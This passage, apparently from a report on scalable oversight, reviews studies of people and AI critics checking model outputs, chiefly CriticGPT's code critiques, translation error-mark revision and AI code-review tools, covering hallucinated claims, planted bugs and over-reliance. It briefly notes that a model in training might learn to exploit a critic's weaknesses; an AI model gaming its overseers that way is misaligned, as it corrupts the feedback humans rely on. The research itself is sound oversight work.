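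Such highlights don't remove the risk of over-reliance. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) had people check facts with a model's highlights, then repeated the task without the highlights in case they had biased people's perception. *LongEval* (2023) found highlights useful mainly for summaries that were mostly correct and copied the source nearly word for word. Annotators still had to search the rest of the document to mark a statement as wrong with confidence. *UniSumEval* (2024) showed annotators the source sentences most similar to the claim they were checking, and used attention checks with known answers for 20% of their tasks to catch people who blindly endorsed the AI.

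*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared evidence with explanations, testing both on AI-generated answers to questions about documents rather than on summaries. People who saw retrieved passages judged the answers about as well as people with the full document, and faster. People who saw a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

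An earlier OpenAI project went further by having people judge summaries of books they had not read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize whole novels by summarizing short sections, then summarizing those summaries, and so on. People rated each higher-level summary by comparing it with the model's summaries of the smaller parts. Reading the book would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

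This help can hide errors as well as save time. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only a short extract, summarized this as a marriage proposal. A rater who sees only the summary can't catch that mistake. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books in full. Those readers scored the book summaries much lower than raters had scored the individual steps, as one would expect if errors build up from step to step. The project didn't compare assisted and unassisted raters on the same summaries, so we can't tell how much the shortcut reduced accuracy.

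Models have since become good enough at checking some summaries that leaving out the model-alone condition is hard to justify. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 customer-service cases, using an expert's labels as the standard. GPT-4o did better on almost every measure, even though the human verdict was the majority of three passes. It was also about 15 times as fast.

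## Code review with CriticGPT: the three-way comparison

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues ran an experiment that included the model-alone condition missing from the 2022 study of summaries. Contractors, CriticGPT and teams of the two reviewed code, and other contractors graded the critiques without knowing their source. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and made fewer false claims. This is still the main direct comparison of all three conditions for written critiques, though CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 generation and current critic models are much stronger.

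### Training a critic on planted bugs

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. CriticGPT differed in its training data, most of which came from bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted.

A contractor edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function should return a list containing n empty lists. The original line, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates n separate lists. The altered line, `[[]] * n`, creates a single list and refers to it n times. Both versions appear to return the same thing, but with the altered line, adding an item to one inner list adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

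The researchers asked contractors to plant bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Next, the same contractor ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. These rankings were used to train a reward model, and the rest was the same as RLHF for a chatbot, with critiques in place of answers.

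Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when the code had a planted bug than when it was unaltered and they had no known bug to look for. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. But training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. Without the search procedure described below, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. A human partner could most obviously help by catching the kinds of error that CriticGPT neglected.

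### The reviewers, the code and the graders

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so 4% of the time, mostly because it was broken or not in English. In the team condition, they started from a critique written by CriticGPT.

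McAleese and colleagues used two sets of code, both from ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python. One set contained planted bugs that they had held back from training. The other contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had caught, giving the answer a low score and pointing out a clear problem. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. The caught bugs were more natural, but at least one person had found each of them, which should favour the human reviewers. Neither set contained natural bugs that people overlook, which are the bugs raters most need help with.

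Graders saw four critiques of the same answer side by side, along with a description of the known bug. Nobody graded their own work, and a more experienced reviewer checked a sample of the gradings. The researchers calculated how often graders scored one source above another, counting a tie as half a win. They instructed graders to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks.

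Graders agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned the known bug, and less well on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when they had no description of the bug. This disagreement pushes preference rates towards 50%, so a rate of 60% may reflect a larger difference in quality than it seems to.

### What the teams changed

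Reviewers with a pre-filled critique often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged and often deleted them. They reworded comments or added new ones less often. These counts don't show whether the deleted comments were false or the added ones true, so that evidence has to come from the graders.

| | Comprehensiveness | Hallucinated problems and nitpicks | Graders preferred it to an unassisted person's critique |
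|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most | 62.8% (60.5 to 65.1) |
| Team | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% (58.0 to 62.8) |

The preference rates are for the bugs that people had already caught. The ranges in brackets are 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the estimate. 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

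People wrote more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help, but they also reported more hallucinated problems and nitpicks than people working alone. Graders preferred the teams' critiques overall, which suggests they thought the extra coverage outweighed the extra false claims.

The comparison may understate how well people can review code without AI. McAleese and colleagues attribute the unassisted reviewers' weaker performance to three causes, in descending order of importance: they wrote fewer comments when working alone, they lacked some knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the bugs were difficult. Instructions or pay that encouraged longer reviews might have closed part of the gap without any AI. The researchers also say that some people could surely outperform the models, though they regard their reviewers as representative of the contractors who supply training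 data.

The gap between people and models was larger on planted bugs. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than people did, and graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT was trained mostly on bugs like these, so its lead on naturally occurring bugs is probably a better guide to its usefulness.

The 2022 study of summaries found that a model's score for whether a summary contained a flaw picked up things that its written critiques left out. But for code, written critiques sometimes did better than scores. The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

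The teams matched CriticGPT's comprehensiveness. Reviewers may have deleted some true comments about severe bugs and added about as many that CriticGPT had missed, or they may have done almost none of either. In the notation used earlier, (1 − m)a and m(1 − t) were roughly equal, but both could have been large or close to zero. Reviewers could also delete any number of true but minor complaints without affecting comprehensiveness.

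### Who decides that a claim is false

The graders came from the same pool as the reviewers, which may have biased the comparison in the teams' favor. For example, a reviewer might delete a true comment by CriticGPT about an unfamiliar library because it looks wrong. A grader who also doesn't know the library may count that comment as a fake problem when grading CriticGPT's unedited critique. The deletion would then look like an improvement in accuracy, even though it removed a real finding.

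Even experts find it hard to check a critic's claims. In a talk about OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said that very experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether a review comment was correct when the code was not theirs. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right.

The measured rate of hallucinated problems is therefore the rate at which another contractor thought a critique contained one. Contractors who could run the code and had a description of the known bug were probably right most of the time, but the size of the bias is unknown. A check by people who knew the relevant libraries well would have helped.

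### The rate missing from the table

The study's summary table gives preference rates for CriticGPT against people, teams against people, and CriticGPT against ChatGPT. It doesn't give a rate for teams against CriticGPT, which would be the most direct test of whether people improved the model's critiques overall.

OpenAI's announcement emphasized that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This measures how much the model helps people. CriticGPT's unedited critiques did slightly better against people without its help, at 62.8%. Readers who saw only the 60% figure might credit the collaboration with a result that the model achieved alone. The announcement did compare all three conditions on comprehensiveness and hallucinated problems, where the case for teams is stronger.

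The missing rate can be estimated from the two published ones. The researchers summarized preferences with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which the gap between two ratings determines how often one side should win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

CriticGPT's 62.8% win rate against unassisted people corresponds to a lead of 91 Elo points, and the teams' 60.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of 73. CriticGPT is therefore 18 points ahead of the teams, which implies that graders would prefer its critiques to theirs about 52.5% of the time.

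The uncertainty is much larger than the lead. If the errors in the two published rates are independent, a 95% interval for the implied rate runs from about 46% to 59%. The estimate also assumes that a source's strength doesn't depend on its opponent. That might not hold here, because a grader who saw the team's critique next to CriticGPT's would notice which comments the reviewer had removed. These figures give no reason to think that graders preferred the teams to the model, but they don't rule out a modest preference either way.

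The teams were as comprehensive as CriticGPT and made fewer false claims, so it is slightly surprising that they did not do better overall. Most likely, comparing each of them with a third party was too noisy to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. Reviewers may also have made the critiques worse in ways that the separate questions didn't cover, for example by deleting minor comments that graders found useful.

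### A critic that can be more or less cautious

Comparing a team with the model at the same rate of false claims requires a critic that can be made more or less cautious. McAleese and colleagues produced one with Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques of the same code and uses the reward model to choose among them.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to keep quoting passages when it might otherwise have stopped:

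1. Start a critique with the mark that opens a quotation, so that the model has to select some part of the code and comment on it. Generate four versions (n = 4).
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two (k = 2).
3. Remove the end-of-text mark from both, along with any last paragraph that doesn't quote the code. Open another quotation and generate four continuations of each.
4. Score the eight results, keep the best two and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds in total (d = 4).
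5. Choose a winner from the candidates of all four rounds.

The opening round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight, which makes 28. In general the number is n × (k × (d − 1) + 1). The winner is the candidate with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

The length bonus controls how expansive the critic is. The following scores are made up to show how it works:

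| Candidate | Reward model's score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Four passages | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| Five passages | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

Without a bonus, the short critique ranks first because the reward model scores it highest. With a small bonus, the critique with four passages ranks first, and with a large bonus, the longest one does, despite its low score from the reward model. Changing the bonus doesn't require retraining the model.

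The researchers tried four sizes of bonus, which led CriticGPT to quote an average of two, three, four or five passages. In most of the study, "CriticGPT" means the version that averages four.

### Beyond the model's curve

For each setting, the researchers then used the bugs that people had already caught to measure how comprehensive the critiques were and how many spurious claims they made, counting both hallucinated problems and nitpicks. As the bonus grew, CriticGPT covered more of the severe problems and made more spurious claims. Plotted against each other, the two measures form a curve along which CriticGPT can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. The same search improved ChatGPT's critiques but gave a narrower range of trade-offs.

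The teams lay beyond this curve, since no setting of CriticGPT was as comprehensive as they were while making as few spurious claims. Turning down the length bonus could have reduced spurious claims to the teams' level, but CriticGPT would then have found fewer problems than the teams.

This means the reviewers must have either chosen their deletions fairly well or replaced what they lost. Careless shortening cannot explain the teams' accuracy, because deleting comments at random removes real bugs along with false ones. The reviewers also separated good comments from bad ones better than the reward model did, even though it had learned from contractors' judgements.

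The comparison is well designed, but its result doesn't show that human judgement was what CriticGPT lacked. Reviewers could run the code and look things up, while CriticGPT could only read the question and the answer. If a comment claims that a function crashes on an empty list, a reviewer can run the function, see that it works, and delete the comment. A critic that could run code might do the same without human help.

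The curve also describes one family of models with one search budget. A better reward model or a longer search could move it closer to the teams, probably for much less than paying a programmer for fifty minutes. And because graders decided which claims were spurious, the teams' distance from the curve may partly come from misconceptions that graders and reviewers shared.

Two further conditions would have made the result easier to interpret. Letting some reviewers delete comments but not add them would have separated the value of filtering from the value of searching. Combining CriticGPT's comments with those of an unassisted person would have shown whether collaboration was better than pooling their separate work.

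### Two readings of the same result

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind study of how to combine people and AI in fact-checking, says that CriticGPT outperformed individual people but "could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance". McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, say that teams "move beyond the model-only frontier".

Both descriptions fit the data. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, as stated in the caption to the original study's chart. The teams also had no lead in the indirect comparison of overall preference. On any single measure of how much a critique catches or how much graders like it, Jain and colleagues are right that there was no sign of synergy.

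The claim about the frontier concerns coverage and accuracy together. Teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than a version of CriticGPT cautious enough to make as few spurious claims as they did, but not more comprehensive ones than the standard CriticGPT. The CriticGPT study's introduction is easy to misread on this point because it says that teams wrote more comprehensive critiques while also better avoiding nitpicks and hallucinations.

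The frontier is the more informative test for anyone deciding whether to employ reviewers. At equal coverage, fewer false claims are better however little harm each one does, so the employer only has to decide whether the improvement justifies the reviewers' wages. Jain and colleagues cite the trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination as an example of a weakness specific to AI. They suggest that a model in training might learn to exploit such a weakness, and that a combination of people and AI could be harder to fool.

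### Second looks at "flawless" answers

Contractors had either planted or already caught the bugs in the main experiment. McAleese and colleagues also looked for problems that people had missed. They used CriticGPT, without the search procedure, to write one critique of each answer in a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of the tasks didn't involve code, so this also tested whether CriticGPT could work outside the area it was trained in.

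Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding problems. If CriticGPT tends to flag the worse answers, people would find more problems in the flagged group even if they never saw a critique.

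How much this matters depends on f, the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, which the study doesn't give. The procedure downgraded 24% × f of all the "flawless" answers. Without critiques, the rate of poor ratings among flagged answers could be at most 6%/f, which would happen if CriticGPT had flagged every answer that a second rater disliked.

| Share flagged (f) | Downgraded, out of all "flawless" answers | How much of the 24% CriticGPT's choice of answers could explain |
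|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | All of it |
| 25% | 6% | All of it |
| 50% | 12% | At most 12 points |
| 100% | 24% | 6 points |

If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, reading the critiques may have made no difference to the contractors' ratings. If it flagged half, at least 12 of the 24 points must come from the critiques' effect on the contractors who read them.

Such an effect could be good or bad, since a critique can also persuade the reader of a flaw that doesn't exist. The contractors were not agreeing with everything, because they gave no large downgrade to about three quarters of the flagged answers. But nobody with independent knowledge of the right answers checked the downgrades. Having contractors review half of the flagged answers without the critiques, then comparing the two halves, would show the effect of reading them. Experts could then check how many of the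 extra downgrades were deserved.

The result is stronger as evidence that critics can direct people's attention. Whatever the value of f, contractors were four times as likely to give a poor rating when reviewing a flagged answer as when rechecking a typical "flawless" one. If most of the downgrades were right, flagging would save a lot of review work for a company with far more training data than it can check twice. Prioritizing answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly further raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of hallucinated problems.

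### The limits that the researchers set out

The most important limitation is that McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and so to a better model. Ideally, they would have trained one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, but they considered this too expensive.

They also say the assumption could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but add new ones of its own. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out across many ratings, but a critic makes the same mistake every time, and training can exploit that. OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. An early critic also did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to hard competition problems.

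Other limitations concern the tasks and the critic:

- The pieces of code were usually short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files in a project.
- The study didn't investigate bugs whose causes are spread across many lines, which are harder to describe in a comment on one passage.
- Hallucinated problems and nitpicks were still quite common after training had reduced them.
- CriticGPT wrote one critique and could not answer questions about it. A reviewer who doubted a comment had to investigate alone.

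The researchers did not release their dataset, because it came from the data used to train ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore can't have better-informed graders grade the code critiques again, as they could for the 2022 summaries, or calculate the missing preference rate between teams and CriticGPT.

### No repeat with a stronger critic

No one seems to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison using a critic model from 2025 or 2026. In November 2026, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, which studies how many errors AI reviewers can find in code, still cited the CriticGPT study for the finding that a human-plus-model team hallucinates less than the model alone.

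OpenAI's later work on code review moved away from the three-way comparison. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their own reviewer, part of the company's Codex coding system, can read a whole project and run code. They varied its instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and drew a new curve of bugs found against false alarms, but they did not include a human-plus-model team.

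Programmers altered their code in 52.7% of cases where the reviewer commented on a proposed change. For changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, the figure was 46%. These rates show how often people found comments worth acting on, but a programmer may act on a false claim or ignore a true one. Nobody graded what the same people would have written alone.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) is an observational study of what happened to review comments in software projects, rather than the three-way comparison its title suggests. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. The agents' suggestions may have been worse or addressed less important matters, or developers may have felt freer to ignore them. More than 95% of the agents' comments concerned improvements or defects, while people also asked questions, discussed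 testing and passed on knowledge.

The closest recent experiments compare people, a model and combinations of the two on questions with known answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, according to how confident each was. The combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%. These were single answers rather than critiques, so the small gain doesn't show that critique teams would also gain little.

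The 2024 result may not hold for current critics, because the reviewers' advantage over CriticGPT may have come partly from being able to run the code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 that ability, along with access to the whole project, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A new comparison would have to give the critic the same tools as the reviewers to separate the value of human judgement from the value of running the code.

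## How well people remove the model's false claims

Teams of people and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but only other contractors judged which claims were false. To measure how well people delete false claims, researchers need claims they already know to be false. The best evidence of this kind comes from translation.

To remove a model's false claims, a reviewer has to work out what each comment asserts, find the passage it refers to, look up or test the relevant fact, and then keep, edit or delete the comment. Checking the fact usually takes the most time, and a reviewer can skip it without anyone noticing.

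### Two comments on an encryption function

The encryption example from McAleese and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much work this can be. At least one of CriticGPT's two specific comments on it is a hallucinated bug. The task was to write one Python function that encrypts a string with a secret key and another that decrypts it. The answer, by a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues, begins with the line `from Crypto.Cipher import AES`, which loads an encryption tool. The `encrypt()` function then does its main work in one line:

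```python
c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)
```

This call returns the encrypted message, which the code stores as `c`, and an authentication tag. The `decrypt()` function later turns `c` back into the original message.

According to one comment, the first line should load the library `pycryptodome` under its "preferred namespace", `Cryptodome`, instead of `Crypto`, which risks a collision with PyCrypto, an outdated and insecure library. The reviewer can't check this from the code alone and has to read the library's installation instructions. Its developers publish it as two packages: `pycryptodome`, which installs under the name `Crypto`, and `pycryptodomex`, which installs under the name `Cryptodome`. The collision is a real risk on a computer that has both PyCrypto and `pycryptodome`. But a programmer who changed only the import line would get an error unless they also installed `pycryptodomex`.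 The comment also overstates the danger, because the last stable version of PyCrypto doesn't offer the encryption mode that this code uses (EAX), so a collision would probably crash the program rather than weaken the encryption.

A comment that reports a hallucinated bug can still contain a true warning. The best response may be to rewrite such a comment, but reviewers in the CriticGPT experiment rewrote comments less often than they kept or deleted them.

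The other comment is that the code ignores the authentication tag. A reviewer can confirm this from the code, since the underscore in `c, _` discards the tag and `decrypt()` never checks one. To test whether this matters, the reviewer could encrypt "pay 100", flip one particular bit of the result and decrypt it. The function returns "pay 900" without any warning, so the comment is right.

Running this test also reveals a flaw that neither comment mentions. In Python 3 the library accepts only raw bytes, so `encrypt()` fails on an ordinary text string, which the task required it to handle. A reviewer who judged both comments without running the code could easily miss this.

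### Programmers judging a model's claims

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that many programmers would struggle to spot a model's false claims. In a controlled experiment, 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions, statements about how a piece of code behaves. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

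If we treat each judgement as a decision to keep or delete, the programmers kept 74% of the true claims (t = 0.74) and about 51% of the false ones (k = 0.51). In the earlier illustration, a critic named six of ten real flaws and made four false claims. Filtering at these rates would leave 4.4 true claims and 2.0 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.69, but recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.44. Filtering would be worthwhile only if a false claim did at least 80% as much harm as a missed flaw.

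The comparison is loose because assertions describe what code does, while critique comments describe what is wrong with it. A comment about a crash, for example, may be easier to test.

### Planted false marks in translations

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured deletion more directly. Professional translators revised error marks that a person or an automatic system had already made on translations. They could delete or change any mark and add new ones. The marks followed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which a rater highlights each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and labels it major or minor. A translation marked this way is much like a pre-filled critique without explanations.

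Eight translators worked from Chinese into English and ten from English into German, all on news articles. Some revised their own earlier marks, some revised a colleague's, and some revised marks made by either a prompted GPT-4 or a specially trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers didn't tell them where the marks came from.

To test for over-reliance, the researchers planted false marks in one document per language pair. In each segment (usually about a sentence), they highlighted one or two random words, avoiding anything that three earlier raters had marked, and labelled the highlight a major error of a random type. They mixed the false marks with real ones from the rater who had marked the most errors in that document, to make the false ones less obvious.

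In the table, the first figure is for Chinese-English and the second for English-German.

| Marks under revision | Deleted | Changed | Kept as they were | Added, per 100 existing marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false marks | 82.3% / 70.8% | 4.9% / 4.4% | 12.8% / 24.8% | |
| A machine's marks | 28.7% / 24.9% | 23.3% / 27.6% | 48.0% / 47.5% | 174 / 202 |
| Another person's marks | 25.3% / 20.9% | 12.8% / 11.7% | 61.9% / 67.3% | 59 / 55 |
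| The translator's own marks | 10.9% / 10.2% | 7.8% / 6.4% | 81.3% / 83.4% | 30 / 41 |

The translators deleted most of the planted marks, but Riley and colleagues had expected them to delete nearly all. A few translators account for much of the difference. The median translator kept 8.8% of the planted marks in Chinese-English and 13.5% in English-German, while one English-German translator kept 78.8%. If all ten English-German translators revised the test document, leaving that person out would lower the average from 24.8% to about 19%. An organization that relies on people to filter a critic's claims could therefore gain a lot by planting a few false claims to find out who isn't checking.

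The planted marks were probably easier to reject than a critic's real mistakes. A random word with a random label is often absurd, whereas a hallucinated problem in code can come with a plausible argument and require checking the documentation. The translators also had the source text and the translation on the same screen. But a few of the planted marks may have matched real errors by chance. Translators who revised their own marks added 30 to 41 for every 100 they already had, so the three earlier raters had surely missed some errors too.

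The translators deleted a machine's marks only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than a colleague's, and they even deleted about a tenth of their own. Professionals often disagree about what counts as an error, so deletion rates alone are weak evidence of how many of the machine's marks were false.

A rough estimate is still possible if we assume that translators deleted the machine's false marks as often as the planted ones, and its true marks as often as their own. On that assumption, about a quarter of the machine's marks were false in both language pairs, and after deletion about 6% of the remaining marks were false in Chinese-English and 9% in English-German. If the machine's false marks were more convincing than random ones, as seems likely, the false share was higher than estimated both before and after deletion.

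### Whether the machine's marks improved the result

Translators disagree so much that Riley and colleagues had no answer key for judging the quality of the final marks, so they built a substitute. They first showed that separate groups of raters agreed more closely after revising marks made by people, and took this as evidence that revision improves the marks. They then treated the revised human marks as an approximation of the truth and tested whether translators came closer to it when they started from a machine's marks or from nothing.

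In both language pairs, people who started from a machine's marks agreed more with the standard about which characters were faulty and which of two translations was better, with one tie among the comparisons. They also took 12% less time in Chinese-English and 2% less in English-German. The standard contained no machine marks, so the result isn't circular, although closer agreement between people can also come from shared misconceptions.

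This is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy, because Riley and colleagues didn't score the machine's marks on their own. The machine was probably the weaker critic, since people starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. Removing marks seems to explain little of the improvement. Translators added far more marks than they removed, and the researchers think finding missed errors is a main benefit of revision.

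### An earlier study of pre-filled marks

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had already tried pre-filled error marks with 21 professional translators working into German. They chose a GPT-4-based system that tends to mark too much, reasoning that deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error. The translators edited its marks and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100.

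With the system's help, translators spent 31 seconds per marked error instead of 71, mostly because they marked more errors. The time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52, while the number of marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63, close to the system's own 1.51. Nobody checked whether the additional marks were right, and if many were false, the translators were producing worse lists, though in less time.

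The translators filtered the list to some extent. When the system had marked a single error in a segment, they removed it 28% of the time, which is close to the deletion rates for machine marks in the study by Riley and colleagues. In some of these cases they were only moving the mark, which required deleting it and drawing a new one.

Zouhar and colleagues report that translators ranked the translation systems about as well with assistance as without it, judged against an earlier expert evaluation. Assisted translators also gave scores more similar to each other's than unassisted translators did (a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.38), but people who see the same pre-filled marks may agree because they make the same mistakes.

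One such mistake may have remained after the editing. GPT-4 was one of the translation systems, and both the GPT-4-based marker and the translators who edited its marks ranked it best. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias towards systems that use the same underlying model. Such bias would be worrying in AI supervision, where a company might well use one model both to write answers and to criticize them.

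The study looked for automation bias, its term for blindly accepting the machine's suggestions, in three ways:

- **Changes over time.** Translators made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become more complacent as they went along. This test can't detect people who rely too much on the machine from the start.
- **Attention checks.** The researchers garbled some translations, turning the end of one sentence into "the meeting squirrels are never", and left the nonsense unmarked. Assisted translators marked it 71% of the time and unassisted ones 56%. But assisted translators were less likely to score the garbled version below the original (76% against 86%).
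- **Reactions to a machine error.** Translators accepted 84% of the system's marks in the document just before an attention check and 73% in the document just after it.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. But the attention checks test for omission errors, and the study planted no false marks, so it didn't measure how often people accepted a false claim. The fall to 73% is also hard to interpret. A missed error doesn't show that the system's other marks are false, so translators who trusted it less may have deleted true marks along with false ones.

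### The effort of correcting

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied what affects people's willingness to overrule a machine. Annotators checked AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data, and some had to supply the right answer whenever they marked an entry wrong. This group made significantly fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct entries. A critique tool that requires a reason for each deletion would probably likewise reduce both correct and mistaken deletions.

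Annotators with a more negative view of AI corrected its output more often. They overcorrected more, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. This evidence is limited because more than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven, whereas the translators became warier right after an obvious miss.

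### What developers do with a model's comments

Researchers can also observe what developers do with comments in ordinary code review, where nobody plants false ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reported, as mentioned earlier, that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. It counted a suggestion as adopted only if a developer changed the line in question, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and the change survived in the merged project. The gap was nearly as large for suggestions about defects alone (16.7% against 53.7%), so it isn't just a result of agents commenting on trivial matters.

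It would still be a mistake to conclude that the other 83% of the agents' suggestions were false. The researchers took a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply and classified the reasons:

- 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code.
- 24.0% led the developer to fix the problem in a different way.
- 16.4% were unnecessary or concerned something the code already handled.
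- 11.2% drew a claim that the developer had fixed the problem, though the researchers found no matching change.
- 10.2% conflicted with the developer's preferences.

Developers put off most of the remaining suggestions. If all unadopted suggestions resembled this sample, about 24% of the agents' suggestions overall would be incorrect. That is a big assumption, because 85% to 87% of the reviews that agents started ended without any reply.

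In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a similar number for CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool. They studied 31,073 of its comments that developers had answered, only about 9% of the comments they had collected. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. Of the rejected comments, 43.3% were classed as false positives, which is 24% of all the answered comments. Another 42.0% were valid suggestions that the developer didn't want, such as adding error handling to a prototype.

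Reviewers may need knowledge that isn't in the code under review to rule out a false claim. In one false positive, CodeRabbit warned that a web page could keep requesting more results forever. The developer replied that the server signals whether any results remain, so the loop would stop, but the changed lines didn't show this. The classification also assumes the developer was right. GPT-5.1 assigned most of the labels by reading the replies, and developers may sometimes have dismissed true comments about their own code.

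Other studies count a comment as successful when someone marks its discussion thread as resolved, which gives much higher rates. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* that developers resolved 72.9% of the comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex. They also read 470 unresolved discussions, of which only 67 concerned incorrect suggestions. In 112, the developer said the code was deliberate, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread.

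A closed review thread doesn't prove that the comment was right or that anyone fixed the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. Reformatting the line can make the review comment look outdated even though the function still accepts −3. In simulated project histories, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. These were small artificial programs, so the rate for real projects could be very different.

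Companies that build review tools also report how developers respond to the tools' comments. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's tool, as reported earlier, and Trębacz and colleagues add that more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written guidelines, has an estimated resolution rate near 40%, according to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026). Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers mark less than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect.

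| Tool | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 AI review agents (*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*) | Merged code resembles the suggestion | 16.6% |
| CodeRabbit (Lin and colleagues) | Developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| AutoCommenter (*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*) | Estimated resolution of the comment | near 40% |
| OpenAI's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Author changes the code after the comment | 52.7% |
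| Copilot (Cynthia and colleagues) | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Claude Code's reviewer (Anthropic) | Engineer doesn't mark the finding as incorrect | over 99% |

The rates are higher where success is defined more loosely, so they can't be used to rank the tools. If marking findings is optional for engineers, Anthropic's figure is the least informative about false claims, because every comment they ignore counts in the tool's favour. But its tool also has agents that try to verify each bug before reporting it, so its actual rate of false claims may be low.

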